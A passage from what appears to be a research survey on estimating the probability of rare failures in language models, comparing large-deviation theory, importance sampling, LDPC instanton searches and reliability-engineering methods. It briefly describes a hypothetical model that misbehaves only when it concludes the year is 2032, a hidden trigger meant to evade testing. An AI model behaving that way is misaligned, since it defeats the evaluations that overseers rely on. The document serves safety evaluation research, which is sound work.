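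Tilting works because failing strings look like draws from P*. Csiszár and colleagues show that if P* is unique, then for large n, any fixed number of positions behave like independent draws from P*, given that the rare event has occurred. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves a version for convex sets of histograms, with a threshold on an average as its example.

### Where a single tilt is not enough

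Sanov's theorem concerns long strings over a fixed alphabet, but the strings here have 33 tokens and a language model's vocabulary is much larger than that. *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem* (Csiszár, 2006) gives bounds for strings of finite length n. With k distinct symbols, the probability of a particular histogram P lies between (n + 1)^(−k) exp(−n KL(P‖Q)) and exp(−n KL(P‖Q)). If the only symbols are "marked" and "unmarked", the two bounds differ by a factor of 34² = 1,156. If all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models count as separate symbols, they differ by a factor with nearly 74,000 digits. The theorem is therefore of little use for 33-token strings unless a score first sorts the vocabulary into a few classes.

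A single tilt can also miss part of the failing set. Suppose there are two kinds of marked token, red and blue, each with probability 0.1, and a string fails if it contains 15 or more of either kind. The true failure probability is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. A distribution tilted toward red tokens produces a blue failure only about twice in ten billion samples. In any practical run, the estimate would settle near 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and the error would not show in the scatter of the samples.

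*Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) describes the standard remedy for continuous inputs, which starts by finding all the "dominating points". Each is the most likely way to fail within its part of the failure region. The method then samples from a mixture with one tilted distribution per point. For red and blue tokens, a mixture of two tilts is enough. According to *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), a convex failure region with normal inputs has only one dominating point, but dividing up the failure region of a nonlinear, high-dimensional predictor is hard. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how many kinds of failure there are.

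The theory allows some dependence between tokens. Csiszár and colleagues let the sequence be a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols. They also allow scores for neighbouring pairs, so that "not" followed by "safe" can score differently from either word alone. The conditioned sequence then behaves like a new Markov chain. But this result describes positions far from both ends of a long sequence. Csiszár and colleagues found that the first symbol can follow a different distribution even in simple cases, and in a string of 33 tokens much of the text is near an end. Text from a language model fits the theory even less well, since each token can depend on everything before it.

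An additive score is useless if only combinations of tokens matter. Wu and Hilton mention a model whose target logit is high only when the last two input tokens are the same. If such a repetition always causes the failure and all 48,262 tokens are equally likely, the failure probability is 1/48,262, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. At each position, every token is as common among failing strings as among all strings, so there is no reason to score one token higher than another, and it is easier to list the 48,262 failing pairs.

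### Failures that depend on a few positions

Each of those pairs is a trigger pattern, a choice of tokens at a few positions that causes the failure whatever tokens fill the other positions. The failing set is the union of all trigger patterns. Any failing set can be described this way if a pattern may fix all 33 positions, so the description helps only when the patterns are short. Engineers similarly describe networks and other systems of many components by their minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose joint failure is enough to bring the system down, but would not be enough if any one of them still worked.

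If tokens are independent, the probability of a pattern is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability that a string contains at least one of several patterns is the sum of their probabilities, corrected for strings that contain more than one. Suppose one pattern consists of token a at position 4 and token b at position 5, another consists of b at position 5 and c at position 9, and each token has probability 10⁻³. Each pattern then has probability 10⁻⁶. A string contains both if it has all three tokens in place, which has probability 10⁻⁹, so the total is 2 × 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹ = 1.999 × 10⁻⁶. If the second pattern had a different token at position 5, the two could never occur together, and the total would be exactly 2 × 10⁻⁶. Cut sets do not exclude each other in this way, because any two groups of components can fail at once.

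The plain sum is nearly exact for a few short, rare patterns, but not for many long ones. In the 15-of-33 example, every set of 15 positions gives a trigger pattern with probability 10⁻¹⁵, and these probabilities sum to 1.04 × 10⁻⁶, nearly six times the true value. The sum is too high because it counts a string once for each pattern it contains, and a string with 16 marked tokens contains 16 patterns, while one with 17 contains 136. Correcting for these overlaps pattern by pattern is infeasible with a billion patterns, but the tilted distribution handles this case without that correction. Short patterns suit the repeated-token failure, where tilting each position separately does not help.

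The patterns still have to be found. A pattern of one token at one position works whatever the other tokens are, so one string can test 33 such patterns at once. If every position gets a new token in each string, 48,262 strings cover all 1.6 million combinations of token and position. That is within Wu and Hilton's limit of about 65,000 runs, and it finds even a trigger token so rare that random sampling would need a billion strings to produce it once. A complete test for two-token patterns needs at least 48,262² ≈ 2.3 billion runs, because any given pair of positions can hold that many token pairs and each string contains only one of them. For three-token patterns, it needs at least 1.1 × 10¹⁴. A search could need fewer runs if half a pattern already raised the logit margin, but the definition of a trigger pattern doesn't guarantee this.

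One could also start from a failing string and remove whatever is not needed for the failure. This works well for monotone systems, where breaking another component never repairs the system. An engineer can restore the components of a failed system one by one, leaving broken only those whose repair would bring the system back. The components left broken form a minimal cut set.

Chilappagari, Chertkov and Vasić (2008), in *Provably efficient instanton search algorithm for LDP decoding of LDPC codes*, show how much monotonicity helps in a problem with discrete inputs. A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can correct transmission errors. On the binary symmetric channel, each bit flips independently with the same probability ε. Chilappagari and colleagues prove that the paper's linear programming (LP) decoder fails exactly when the flipped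 bits include at least one minimal failing pattern, which they call an instanton, so flipping more bits never turns a failure into a success.

The search starts from a random set of flips that makes the decoder fail. The decoder's wrong answer identifies another failing set, usually a smaller one. If the set does not shrink, the algorithm tries removing each flip in turn and stops when every removal leads to correct decoding. In one run, the number of flips fell from 12 to 9, then 6, then 5. A search that starts with k flips takes at most 2k steps.

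Chilappagari and colleagues ran 2,000 searches on a 155-bit code, each starting from 20 random bit flips. Of these, 720 ended at a failing pattern of five flips, and together they found all 155 failing patterns of that size. There are about 700 million ways to choose five bits out of 155.

Token strings do not have this property. A broken component can be restored to a working state, but a token can only be replaced by another token, which may cause a failure of its own or suppress the existing one. Nor can anyone check that a pattern causes failure "whatever the other positions hold", since a two-token pattern leaves 48,262³¹ ways to fill the rest. An analyst can instead fill the other positions at random and count the failures. If 10,000 random completions all fail, the failure rate given the pattern is at least 99.97% with 95% confidence. That is good enough for estimation, because the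 pattern's probability times this rate is a lower bound on p. But the analyst must start with a failing string, and finding one without guidance takes about 1/p random samples.

### Rare departures from a default

When flips are rare, a decoder's minimal failing patterns also give its failure probability. A particular set of k bits flips with probability ε^k, so the 155 patterns of five flips contribute about 155ε⁵, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.01 and 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ at ε = 0.001. All other minimal patterns need at least six flips, and there are finitely many of them, so their share of the total vanishes as ε goes to zero.

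*Instanton-based Techniques for Analysis and Reduction of Error Floors of LDPC Codes* (Chilappagari, Chertkov and colleagues, 2009) applies this approximation to several decoders and channels. On a log-log plot of failure rate against ε, the slope at small ε equals the size of the smallest failing pattern, which is 5 for the linear-programming decoder and 3 for the simpler Gallager A decoder. Adding flips to a failing pattern can make Gallager A succeed, so its failures are not monotone. The small-noise limit does not require monotonicity, but the search for failing patterns loses its guarantee without it.

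The same paper also covers a channel with Gaussian noise. There, an instanton is a failing noise vector of locally minimal length, and the formula includes a correction for the curvature of the failure boundary. The instanton is therefore a design point, and the correction is SORM's. On the binary symmetric channel, the number of flips replaces the length, and a count of patterns replaces the curvature correction.

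How small ε must be depends on how quickly the number of larger failures grows. The table shows this for the 15-of-33 example, where ε is the probability of a marked token and the small-noise formula is 1,037,158,320 × ε¹⁵.

| ε | True probability | Small-noise formula | Share of failures with exactly 15 marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.8 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 88% |
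| 0.3 | 0.044 | 14.9 | 55% |

At ε = 0.3 the formula no longer gives a probability at all.

Ordinary token distributions have no such small parameter. The natural default at each position is the most frequent token, but even "the" makes up only about one word in twenty of English text, so about 95% of positions depart from the default (ε ≈ 0.95). Wu and Hilton's word-frequency distributions are of this kind.

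A small ε does exist for accidental changes to a fixed prompt. If typing or transcription errors replace each of 33 tokens with probability 0.001, then 97% of the prompts arrive intact and nearly all the rest contain a single error. An analyst can sample prompts with exactly one error and multiply their failure rate by 0.032, the probability of one error. If one in 10,000 such prompts fails, single errors contribute about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability. If none can fail, prompts with two errors account for most of the failure probability, and the analyst samples those instead.

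When the randomness is in the model's output, the sampling temperature T can provide a small parameter. A token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T), and the default is the response at temperature zero. Choosing a token whose logit is 2 below the top token's multiplies the response's weight by e⁻² ≈ 0.14 at temperature 1, but by e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at temperature 0.2. As T goes to zero, most of the failure probability comes from the failing response with the smallest total gap from the top logits. Because gaps differ from token to token, this response need not have the fewest departures from the top token.

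At ordinary temperatures, many less likely failures can together outweigh this advantage. Suppose one failing response has a total gap of 4 and a thousand others each have a total gap of 5. Ignoring the normalizing constants, which approach 1 as T falls, the thousand together are 368 times as likely as the one at T = 1, and still 6.7 times as likely at T = 0.2. The single response is more likely than the others combined only below T = 1/ln 1000 ≈ 0.14. Lowering the temperature also changes the distribution, and therefore the failure probability. The likeliest failure at T = 0.1 may account for very little of the failure probability at T = 1, a temperature many systems use.

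### Hamming distance bounds the probability from one side

Without any assumption about the failing set, distance still carries some information. Let f(x) be the smallest number of token replacements that turn x into a failing string, so that f is zero exactly when x fails. Replacing one token changes f by at most 1. For such a function of n independent tokens with mean μ, McDiarmid's inequality limits how often f falls far below μ:

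Pr[f ≤ μ − t] ≤ exp(−2t²/n)

Now set t = μ. The event on the left is then f ≤ 0, which is failure itself, so p ≤ exp(−2μ²/n). Solving for μ gives

μ ≤ √(n ln(1/p) / 2)

With n = 33 and p = 10⁻⁹, μ is at most 18.5, so a random string is on average at most 18.5 replacements away from a failure, even though failures are this rare. Information theorists call results of this type blowing-up lemmas. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026) and *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) both derive theirs from McDiarmid's inequality in this way. The first also bounds the spread around the mean, which here implies that at least 99% of strings are within 28 replacements of a failure.

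A second argument gives a slightly stronger result. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) presents an inequality for pairing strings from two distributions. In the closest pairing, the strings differ on average at no more than √(n × KL/2) positions, where KL is the relative entropy between the distributions. For the failing strings relative to all strings, KL is ln(1/p). Random strings can therefore be paired with random failing strings so that the two differ on average at no more than 18.5 positions, even though the partner is a typical failure and not the nearest one.

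But we cannot use the bound to infer p from a short distance. If failure depends on one trigger token of probability 10⁻⁹ at one position, every string is at most one replacement away from failing. In the 15-of-33 example the average distance is 11.7, yet failure is about 180 times more probable than with the single trigger token.

Only a large distance is informative, because it implies that p is small, but a large distance is hard to establish. Finding a failing string five replacements away shows that the distance is at most five, whereas bounding p requires a lower bound on the distance. To get one, the analyst would have to rule out all closer failures, and there are 1.2 trillion strings at distance 2 alone. Even an average distance of 3 would only show that p is at most 0.58. To show that p is at most 10⁻⁹, the average would have to be at least 18.5.

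Distance alone does not determine probability in normal space either. If the nearest failure is at β = 6 in 33 dimensions, the failure region could be anything from a tiny ball around that point, with almost no probability, to everything at distance 6 or more from the origin, with a probability of about 0.33. FORM's estimate, Φ(−6) ≈ 10⁻⁹, is exact only for a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. If the boundary is smooth, SORM can correct the estimate for curvature.

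### A hash function: an easy estimate without local structure

A nearby failure may also be impossible to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) points out that the usual proofs show that a nearby member of the failure set exists, but not how to find it. It cites an earlier algorithm that efficiently finds a member within about √n replacements, but only for sets whose probability is at least one over a power of log n. Failures with probability 10⁻⁹ are far too rare for that guarantee to apply.

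Wu and Hilton use a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input to show that an input can exist and still be impractical to find. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate. If we treat the hash as a random function, each output has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸, so around 3 × 10⁷⁷ strings of 33 tokens should produce it.

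To see what surrounds a failing string, consider a weaker target, where failure means that the hash begins with 30 zero bits. This has probability 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A failing string has 1.6 million neighbours at distance 1, and the expected number of failures among them is 0.0015, the same as for a string that does not fail. No token makes failure noticeably more likely, so there are no tokens to tilt the sampling toward. Fixing two or three positions leaves the probability practically unchanged, so there are no short trigger patterns. At distance 2, every string has more than a thousand failing neighbours, but they are scattered among 1.2 trillion others. Finding one takes about a billion attempts, as many as drawing strings at random. With all 256 bits prescribed, the same search is infeasible.

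The estimate depends on knowing the function. Hilton's (2025) talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, applies the idea to a model that misbehaves only when it concludes that the year is 2032. Suppose three neurons each check one detail of the input, such as the president's name, and the misbehaviour requires all three to fire. An analyst who finds this structure in the network can see that the failure is possible without writing a convincing document from 2032. If each neuron fires on one input in a thousand, and the three details vary independently, the probability that all three fire is 10⁻⁹. Independence is an assumption, as randomness is for the hash. If the same inputs tend to make all three neurons fire, the true probability could be as high as one in a thousand.

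## Benchmarks from reliability engineering with discrete inputs or many dimensions

A string of tokens is both discrete and long, and either property could make a design point unusable. Reliability engineers have dealt with the two properties separately. In a power grid or road network, each line or road is in one of a few states, and engineers estimate rare failures of such systems without a design point. Other problems have hundreds of continuous inputs, and these do have a design point, but it can be misleading.

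### Cross-entropy sampling for networks

*Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) studies networks whose components each take one of a few states. A network fails when a score g, such as the flow it can still carry minus the flow it must carry, is zero or negative. Chan and colleagues keep the states discrete and look for a good importance-sampling distribution over them. They note that turning the states into normal variables first makes the problem harder, and that their sampling algorithm then often fails to converge.

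In the simplest family of such distributions the components are independent, and each has its own probability for each state. The best member of the family, measured by relative entropy, gives every state the frequency it has among failing inputs. In the 15-of-33 example, this rule gives a marked token probability 0.46 at each position, almost the same as the tilted distribution's 0.455. Nobody knows these frequencies in advance, so the cross-entropy method approaches them in rounds:

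1. Draw N samples from the current distribution (at first, the original one) and compute g for each.
2. Weight each sample by Φ(−g/σ), times the ratio of its original to its current probability. A small σ favours samples close to failure. The algorithm lowers σ only as far as the weights stay reasonably even.
3. Set the probability of each state to its weighted frequency in the sample.
4. Repeat until the weighting closely matches a plain split into failed and safe samples, then use the final distribution for importance sampling.

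The cross-entropy method needs a graded g, but it does not need a gradient or a nearest failure. In the first test, each of 50 components fails with probability 0.001. Ten of them count double, thirty count once and ten do not count, and the system fails when the total reaches 6. The exact probability of system failure is 1.387 × 10⁻⁷. About 86% of it comes from three of the components that count double failing together, which can happen in 120 equally probable ways. A search for the most probable failure would find 120 tied candidates, whereas the cross-entropy method only has to make all ten of these components fail more often in its samples.

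### The zero-count problem

The standard version of the method nevertheless gave estimates that were 37.5% too low on average. With 2,000 samples in the first round, a component that fails once in a thousand times has a 13.5% chance of never failing in the sample. Step 3 then sets its failure probability to zero, and no later round can correct this, because the failed state never occurs again. Statisticians call this the zero-count problem. The probability that none of three such components is set to zero in the first round is 0.865³ ≈ 0.65, so this effect alone would make the estimate about 35% too low on average. With 500 samples per round, the estimate was almost 100% too low.

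The error can be hard to notice. In a three-state version of the test, the estimates from repeated runs scattered by only 12% but were again 37.5% too low on average.

Chan and colleagues' remedy is Bayesian. They add b imaginary observations of every state before computing the frequencies, so a state with weighted frequency v gets the probability

(Nv + b) / (N + bn)

where n is the number of states. No state can then drop to zero. The table compares the two versions on all four tests, with b = 5 in the first and b = 10 in the others.

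| Test | Components and states | Failure probability | Standard version, average error | Bayesian version, average error | Bayesian version, scatter | Bayesian version, evaluations of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 50 with 2 states | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | −37.5% | +1.1% | 12% | 4,127 |
| Weighted sum | 50 with 3 states | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | −37.5% | −1.4% | 11% | 5,997 |
| Flow through a network | 20 with 3 states | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | −25.3% | −2.1% | 9% | 8,650 |
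| Cascading power failure | 46 with 2 states | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | −40.9% | −0.9% | 14% | 5,000 |

Only the first reference value is exact. The one for the power grid comes from a million random samples, of which about 93 failed, so it is uncertain by about 10%. The standard version's errors are far too large for uncertainty in the reference values to explain.

In the flow test, the final distribution also showed where the network is weak. With b = 1, the probability that an edge carries nothing rose from 0.001 to 0.33 for edge 14 and to between 0.12 and 0.18 for five other edges. It hardly changed for the remaining fourteen.

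The power-grid test is a simplified model of the high-voltage network in the northeastern United States. When a line fails, the current takes other routes and may overload more lines, and the system counts as failed once it cannot serve 30% of the demand. Such a network need not be monotone, since an additional broken line does not always make things worse. Many older network methods, including those built on minimal cut sets, rely on monotonicity, but cross-entropy sampling does not. That is encouraging for token strings, which are not monotone either. Token strings also have a graded score, the logit margin, and their 33 positions are fewer than the 50 components of the first test. However, a token in Wu and Hilton's models has 48,262 possible states, compared with two or three for a network component.

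### What a large vocabulary does to the method

Suppose all 48,262 tokens are equally likely and a tenth of them are marked. A round of 1,000 samples contains about 990 different tokens at any one position, so the standard update gives the other 98% probability zero. Over 33 positions, only about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of all strings can still be sampled. In the 15-of-33 example, the estimate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶³ instead of the correct 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the first round used all 65,000 model runs in Wu and Hilton's budget, 26% of the vocabulary would remain unseen at each position, and the estimate would be about 18,000 times too small.

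The Bayesian correction does not help here. With N = 1,000 and b = 5, there are 241,310 imaginary observations, so the real samples get only 0.4% of the weight. If the samples alone would raise the probability of a marked token from 0.1 to 0.455, the update would raise it only to 0.101. The estimate would no longer be biased, but the method would be little better than plain sampling. Giving the real samples half the weight would take 241,310 samples per round, nearly four times Wu and Hilton's budget. In the 50-component test, a prior ruined the estimate even though it left the samples a third of the weight. Chan and colleagues warn that the zero-count problem can return when a component has too many states.

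Grouping the tokens would remove the problem. If a score sorted the vocabulary into ten classes at each position, the same 1,000 samples would have 95% of the weight, and the method could adjust the probabilities of the classes without changing the proportions within each class. But the classes would have to separate tokens that promote the failure from tokens that do not. The networks already had this separation, because each component had one or two known damaged states.

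### Failures that depend on combinations

An independent distribution can also be the wrong shape, however many samples the analyst has. If KL is the relative entropy from the distribution of failing inputs to the sampling distribution, the relative error of an estimate from N samples is at least

√((exp(KL) − 1) / N)

For the model that fails when the last two tokens are the same, the best independent distribution is the original one, and the KL is ln 48,262 ≈ 10.8. With any independent distribution, an error of 10% requires at least 4.8 million samples, the same number that plain sampling needs.

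*Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) addresses this weakness by mixing several independent distributions. One might describe failures in the north of a network and another failures in the south. The algorithm alternates between estimating which distribution each sample belongs to and refitting the distributions to their samples, again adding imaginary observations to prevent zero probabilities. It chooses the number of distributions with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. The mixtures clearly outperformed a single independent distribution in a simple illustration, a benchmark study and a practical application.

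A mixture would suit a language model with two or three kinds of failure, like the red and blue tokens. For the repeated token, ten parts that each cover a tenth of the vocabulary reduce the required samples only tenfold, and removing the difficulty altogether takes one part for each token in the vocabulary. Each part also has many parameters to fit. An independent distribution has 40 free probabilities for the 20-edge flow network and about 1.6 million for 33 tokens.

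### Systems that return only a few states

Vořechovský's method, which predicts the result for an untested input from nearby tested ones, handles the reverse case of continuous inputs and a discrete result. It allows for inputs where the simulation gives no result because the solver did not converge. The next test is the point expected to determine the state of inputs that carry the largest share of the total probability. The same rule favours large unexplored regions at first and the boundary between safe and failed inputs later. The method can also handle several separate failure regions.

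A language model has the opposite combination. Its logit margin is a graded result, but no distance between inputs is known to predict it. The margin also does not show which of the 1.6 million possible single-token replacements would bring a string closer to the target.

### A graded score can mislead with two continuous inputs

Cross-entropy sampling and splitting both use g to move toward failure, so they depend on g decreasing in the directions that lead there. Breitung's counterexamples for splitting all have two continuous inputs, so neither discreteness nor high dimension explains why splitting fails in them.

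In one of them, a system fails when u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. With a linear score for each component, splitting gives the correct failure probability, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaces the second score with an S-shaped curve that has the same zero, so the failure region is unchanged, and reports an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about a hundred times too small. The printed formula does not explain this result, because near the origin the S-curve is the smaller of the two scores and should draw the samples toward the more likely failure, u₂ below −4. Breitung's piecewise linear example is sounder evidence, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO confirmed it with repeated runs.

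In another case, one variable is normal near its mean but has a much heavier tail beyond 3.5. Splitting extrapolates from samples near the origin, which don't show that tail, so it moves toward failures on the horizontal axis although the nearest one is on the vertical axis. A third system has four equally near design points. Of 50 runs, splitting found all four in only nine and just one in another. Breitung expects missed design points to bias the estimate downward. The effect should be mild in this symmetric system, because the four regions shrink at the same rate and a run that has lost one still measures the right conditional probabilities. If the regions were unequal, losing the largest would affect the estimate a great deal.

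The logit margin could mislead in the same way. In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves when three neurons all fire, the margin might hardly change when only one or two of them fire. A search guided by the margin would then move toward inputs that raise it for other reasons. Breitung's remedy is to go back to design points and start the search from several places, but this isn't possible for tokens because they have no design point.

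### Where failures lie when there are many inputs

High dimension causes a different problem. With 512 standard normal inputs, a common size for the internal state of a small transformer, a random point's distance from the origin is close to √512 ≈ 22.6, and 99% of points lie at distances between 20.8 and 24.5. The shell that holds nearly all the probability is called the important ring. The probability density is highest at the origin, but there is almost no volume near it. *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) uses this geometry to explain how well-known reliability methods perform.

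A design point at β = 6 lies far inside the ring. If the boundary is flat, a typical failing input is 6.2 from the origin in the direction of the design point and 22.6 in the other 511 dimensions combined, for a total distance of 23.4. In two dimensions, failures cluster around the design point, but in 512 dimensions they share one coordinate with it and are otherwise ordinary random inputs.

If the boundary is flat, FORM is still exact, because moving sideways does not change whether an input fails. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* similarly concludes that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but that it gives no indication of how accurate it is. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) is more pessimistic about methods that perform well in low dimensions, but finds that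 some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation still work in high dimensions.

A curved failure boundary can make FORM inaccurate. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* includes a test in which a system fails everywhere outside a sphere, with probability 10⁻⁶. All points on the sphere are equally near the origin, but FORM uses only one of them, so it underestimates the probability. With two inputs, the sphere has radius 5.3 and FORM gives 7 × 10⁻⁸. With 100 inputs, the radius is about 13.5 and FORM gives roughly 10⁻⁴¹.

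### How flat the boundary must be

SORM corrects for curvature, but only for curvature measured at the design point, and in many dimensions the failures are far from there. Katsevich and Katsevich show that its relative error is at most of order d²/λ times a measure of how strongly the boundary bends. Here d is the number of sideways dimensions and λ is β². They also prove that this rate cannot be improved in general, using a boundary that curves away from the origin equally in all directions. For that boundary with β = 6, every curvature is 1/6, and one can compute how far SORM is off:

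| Sideways dimensions | d²/λ | SORM estimate divided by true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 278 | about 1,400 |
| 511 | 7,253 | about 10⁴⁶ |

In a second example, the boundary has no curvature at the design point, only a fourth-order term. The leading SORM formula then does not depend on d, so it appears reliable in any dimension. The first correction is −(d² + 2d + 24)/(24λ), which at β = 6 is −17% for d = 10 sideways dimensions and −30,000% for d = 511. A correction as large as the second only shows that the expansion is no longer valid.

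Having many dimensions is harmless if the boundary is flat enough. When Katsevich and Katsevich divide the curvatures in the first example by d, the error bound shrinks to order 1/λ in any dimension. The slope problem with 200 soil variables was probably another such case, since it was nearly linear.

Wang and colleagues state comparable conditions for an importance-sampling method called GeoIS. It draws samples from the law that failures follow around a smooth design point and uses them to correct the SORM estimate. Some of the samples, a tenth or a half in most of the tests, go to the other side of the fitted surface, to catch failures that the quadratic approximation misses. The term that usually dominates the error is

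τ₃ × d / √λ

where τ₃ bounds the third derivative of the boundary near the design point, in units where the design point is at distance 1 from the origin. The guarantee requires this term to be at most 1. With β = 6 and 512 dimensions, d/√λ is 511/6 ≈ 85, so τ₃ must be below 0.012, and the boundary must be almost free of third-order bending.

Two further conditions are even stricter. The first limits the curvatures and the fourth derivative, and in this case it allows no curvature above about 0.0012, less than a hundredth of the 1/6 in the table. The second requires λ to be at least twice the total number of dimensions, which allows at most 18 dimensions at β = 6. For 512 dimensions, β would have to be at least 32, which for a flat boundary means a failure probability of about 10⁻²²⁴. The guarantee therefore does not apply to 512 dimensions at the probabilities that matter for language models,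 even if the boundary is flat.

But these conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and GeoIS worked far outside them. Wang and colleagues tested it on a parabolic boundary with up to 150 sideways dimensions, where d²/λ was 900, and on a diffusion equation with a random coefficient and 149 sideways dimensions, where d²/λ was 1,776. In the diffusion problem, the relative variance of the version with equal shares on both sides stayed close to 1/N, so 5,000 samples gave an error of about 1.4%. A cross-entropy method that fitted a full normal distribution to the same number of samples per round became much worse as the dimension grew, because it had to estimate a whole covariance matrix.

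Each test had a property that favoured GeoIS. A parabola has no third-order bending, and Wang and colleagues attribute the diffusion result to the problem's low intrinsic dimension, meaning that only a few directions affect the outcome much. GeoIS can evidently cope with many dimensions if few of them matter or if the boundary is close to quadratic, but neither test has a boundary that bends irregularly in hundreds of directions.

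### If tokens were continuous

If each token were a single continuous number with a meaningful order, and the margin changed smoothly with it, a string of 33 tokens would have 33 dimensions. At β = 6, d/√λ would be 32/6 ≈ 5.3, and τ₃ could be as large as 0.19. The last of Wang and colleagues' conditions would require β of at least 8.1, so a target with probability 10⁻⁹ would still fall outside the guarantee, but by far less than in 512 dimensions. The analyst could follow a gradient to a design point and sample around it to correct the estimate. Several design points or a misleading margin could still cause trouble, as they do for engineers. So with only 33 inputs, most of the difficulty comes from the large unordered vocabulary.

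The most natural way to make tokens continuous is to let every position hold any vector of 512 numbers, not just the embedding of an actual token. A string would then have 16,896 dimensions, and d/√λ would be about 2,800. The inputs would no longer be discrete, but a design point would be useful only if the boundary were almost flat or if few of those dimensions affected the margin.

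## Measurements: whether similar texts produce similar model outputs

Searching around a known failure, or following a gradient toward one, helps only if similar inputs tend to have similar logit margins. The definition of a language model does not guarantee this, so researchers have to measure it, and the result depends on what "similar" means. Two texts can have nearly the same token embeddings, differ at only a few positions (a small Hamming distance), or have nearly the same meaning. "Always open the valve" and "Never open the valve" differ at one position, and the embeddings of "always" and "never" are probably close because the words occur in similar contexts, yet the sentences have opposite meanings. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning but may change every token.

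### The geometry of token embeddings

If the embeddings of a vocabulary lay on a smooth surface (a manifold), an analyst might be able to move along it from token to token in small steps. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether they do in four open models. On a smooth surface of dimension k, the number of tokens within a radius r of a given token grows like r^k. This growth is a straight line with slope k on logarithmic axes, so a significant change of slope at short range counts against a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a fibre bundle, a more permissive structure in which tokens vary in many directions at short range and in fewer at long range. In a fibre bundle, the slope can fall with distance but cannot rise.

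| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle (short range, long range) | Median dimension (short range, long range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about one token in a thousand, at a significance level of one in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce about as many rejections. But after Robinson and colleagues adjusted for multiple testing, the smallest p-values lie between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, so each model has at least some irregular tokens. The variation in dimension is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a quarter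 of GPT2's tokens have a short-range dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more.

In high dimensions, the nearest token can also be only slightly closer than many others. Near the median GPT2 token, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^389. If it keeps growing at that rate, the thousandth-nearest token is only 1.8% farther away than the nearest. A nearby token also may not be a near-synonym, since many tokens have little meaning of their own. One of the irregular tokens, "aunder", becomes a word only with a prefix, as in "launder".

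Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses. They prove that irregularities can carry over into a model's output under certain conditions, but they did not run such prompts. The inference also doesn't necessarily follow, because a transformer is a continuous function of its embedding vectors, so two tokens that are close enough produce similar outputs however irregular the arrangement around them. Whether real tokens are close enough is an open question. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a direct test that swaps one token for its nearest neighbour in embedding space and compares the distributions of responses to the two prompts. Comparing single responses would not work, because a model that samples its output can answer the same prompt in different ways.

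### Continuous prompts and the tokens nearest them

An experiment suggests that a failing input found by searching the whole vector space may no longer make the model fail once each vector is replaced with the nearest token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained continuous prompts, which are sequences of freely adjustable vectors placed before the input of a fixed GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Each prompt had to make the model perform one of five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. At the same time, a distance penalty pulled each vector toward the embedding of a token in a chosen text unrelated to the task.

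Khashabi and colleagues used 62 such texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 of them random sentences. They translated each trained prompt back into the tokens with the largest dot product. The result overlapped with the irrelevant text by 94% or more on four of the five tasks and by 86% on the fifth. Accuracy was 0.6% to 2.3% lower, in relative terms, than with prompts trained without the penalty. One prompt for sorting news articles by topic translated word for word into an instruction to combine two facts, and it reached 89.2% accuracy. Another, for grading film reviews, translated into a line of C++ code.

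Texts that correctly described the task did no better than irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% with correct descriptions and 1.4% with irrelevant texts, so the nearest tokens carried essentially no information about what a continuous prompt did. This is partly because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token, and a prompt of 14 tokens for this model has about 18,000 adjustable numbers. With only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%. The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On one task, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

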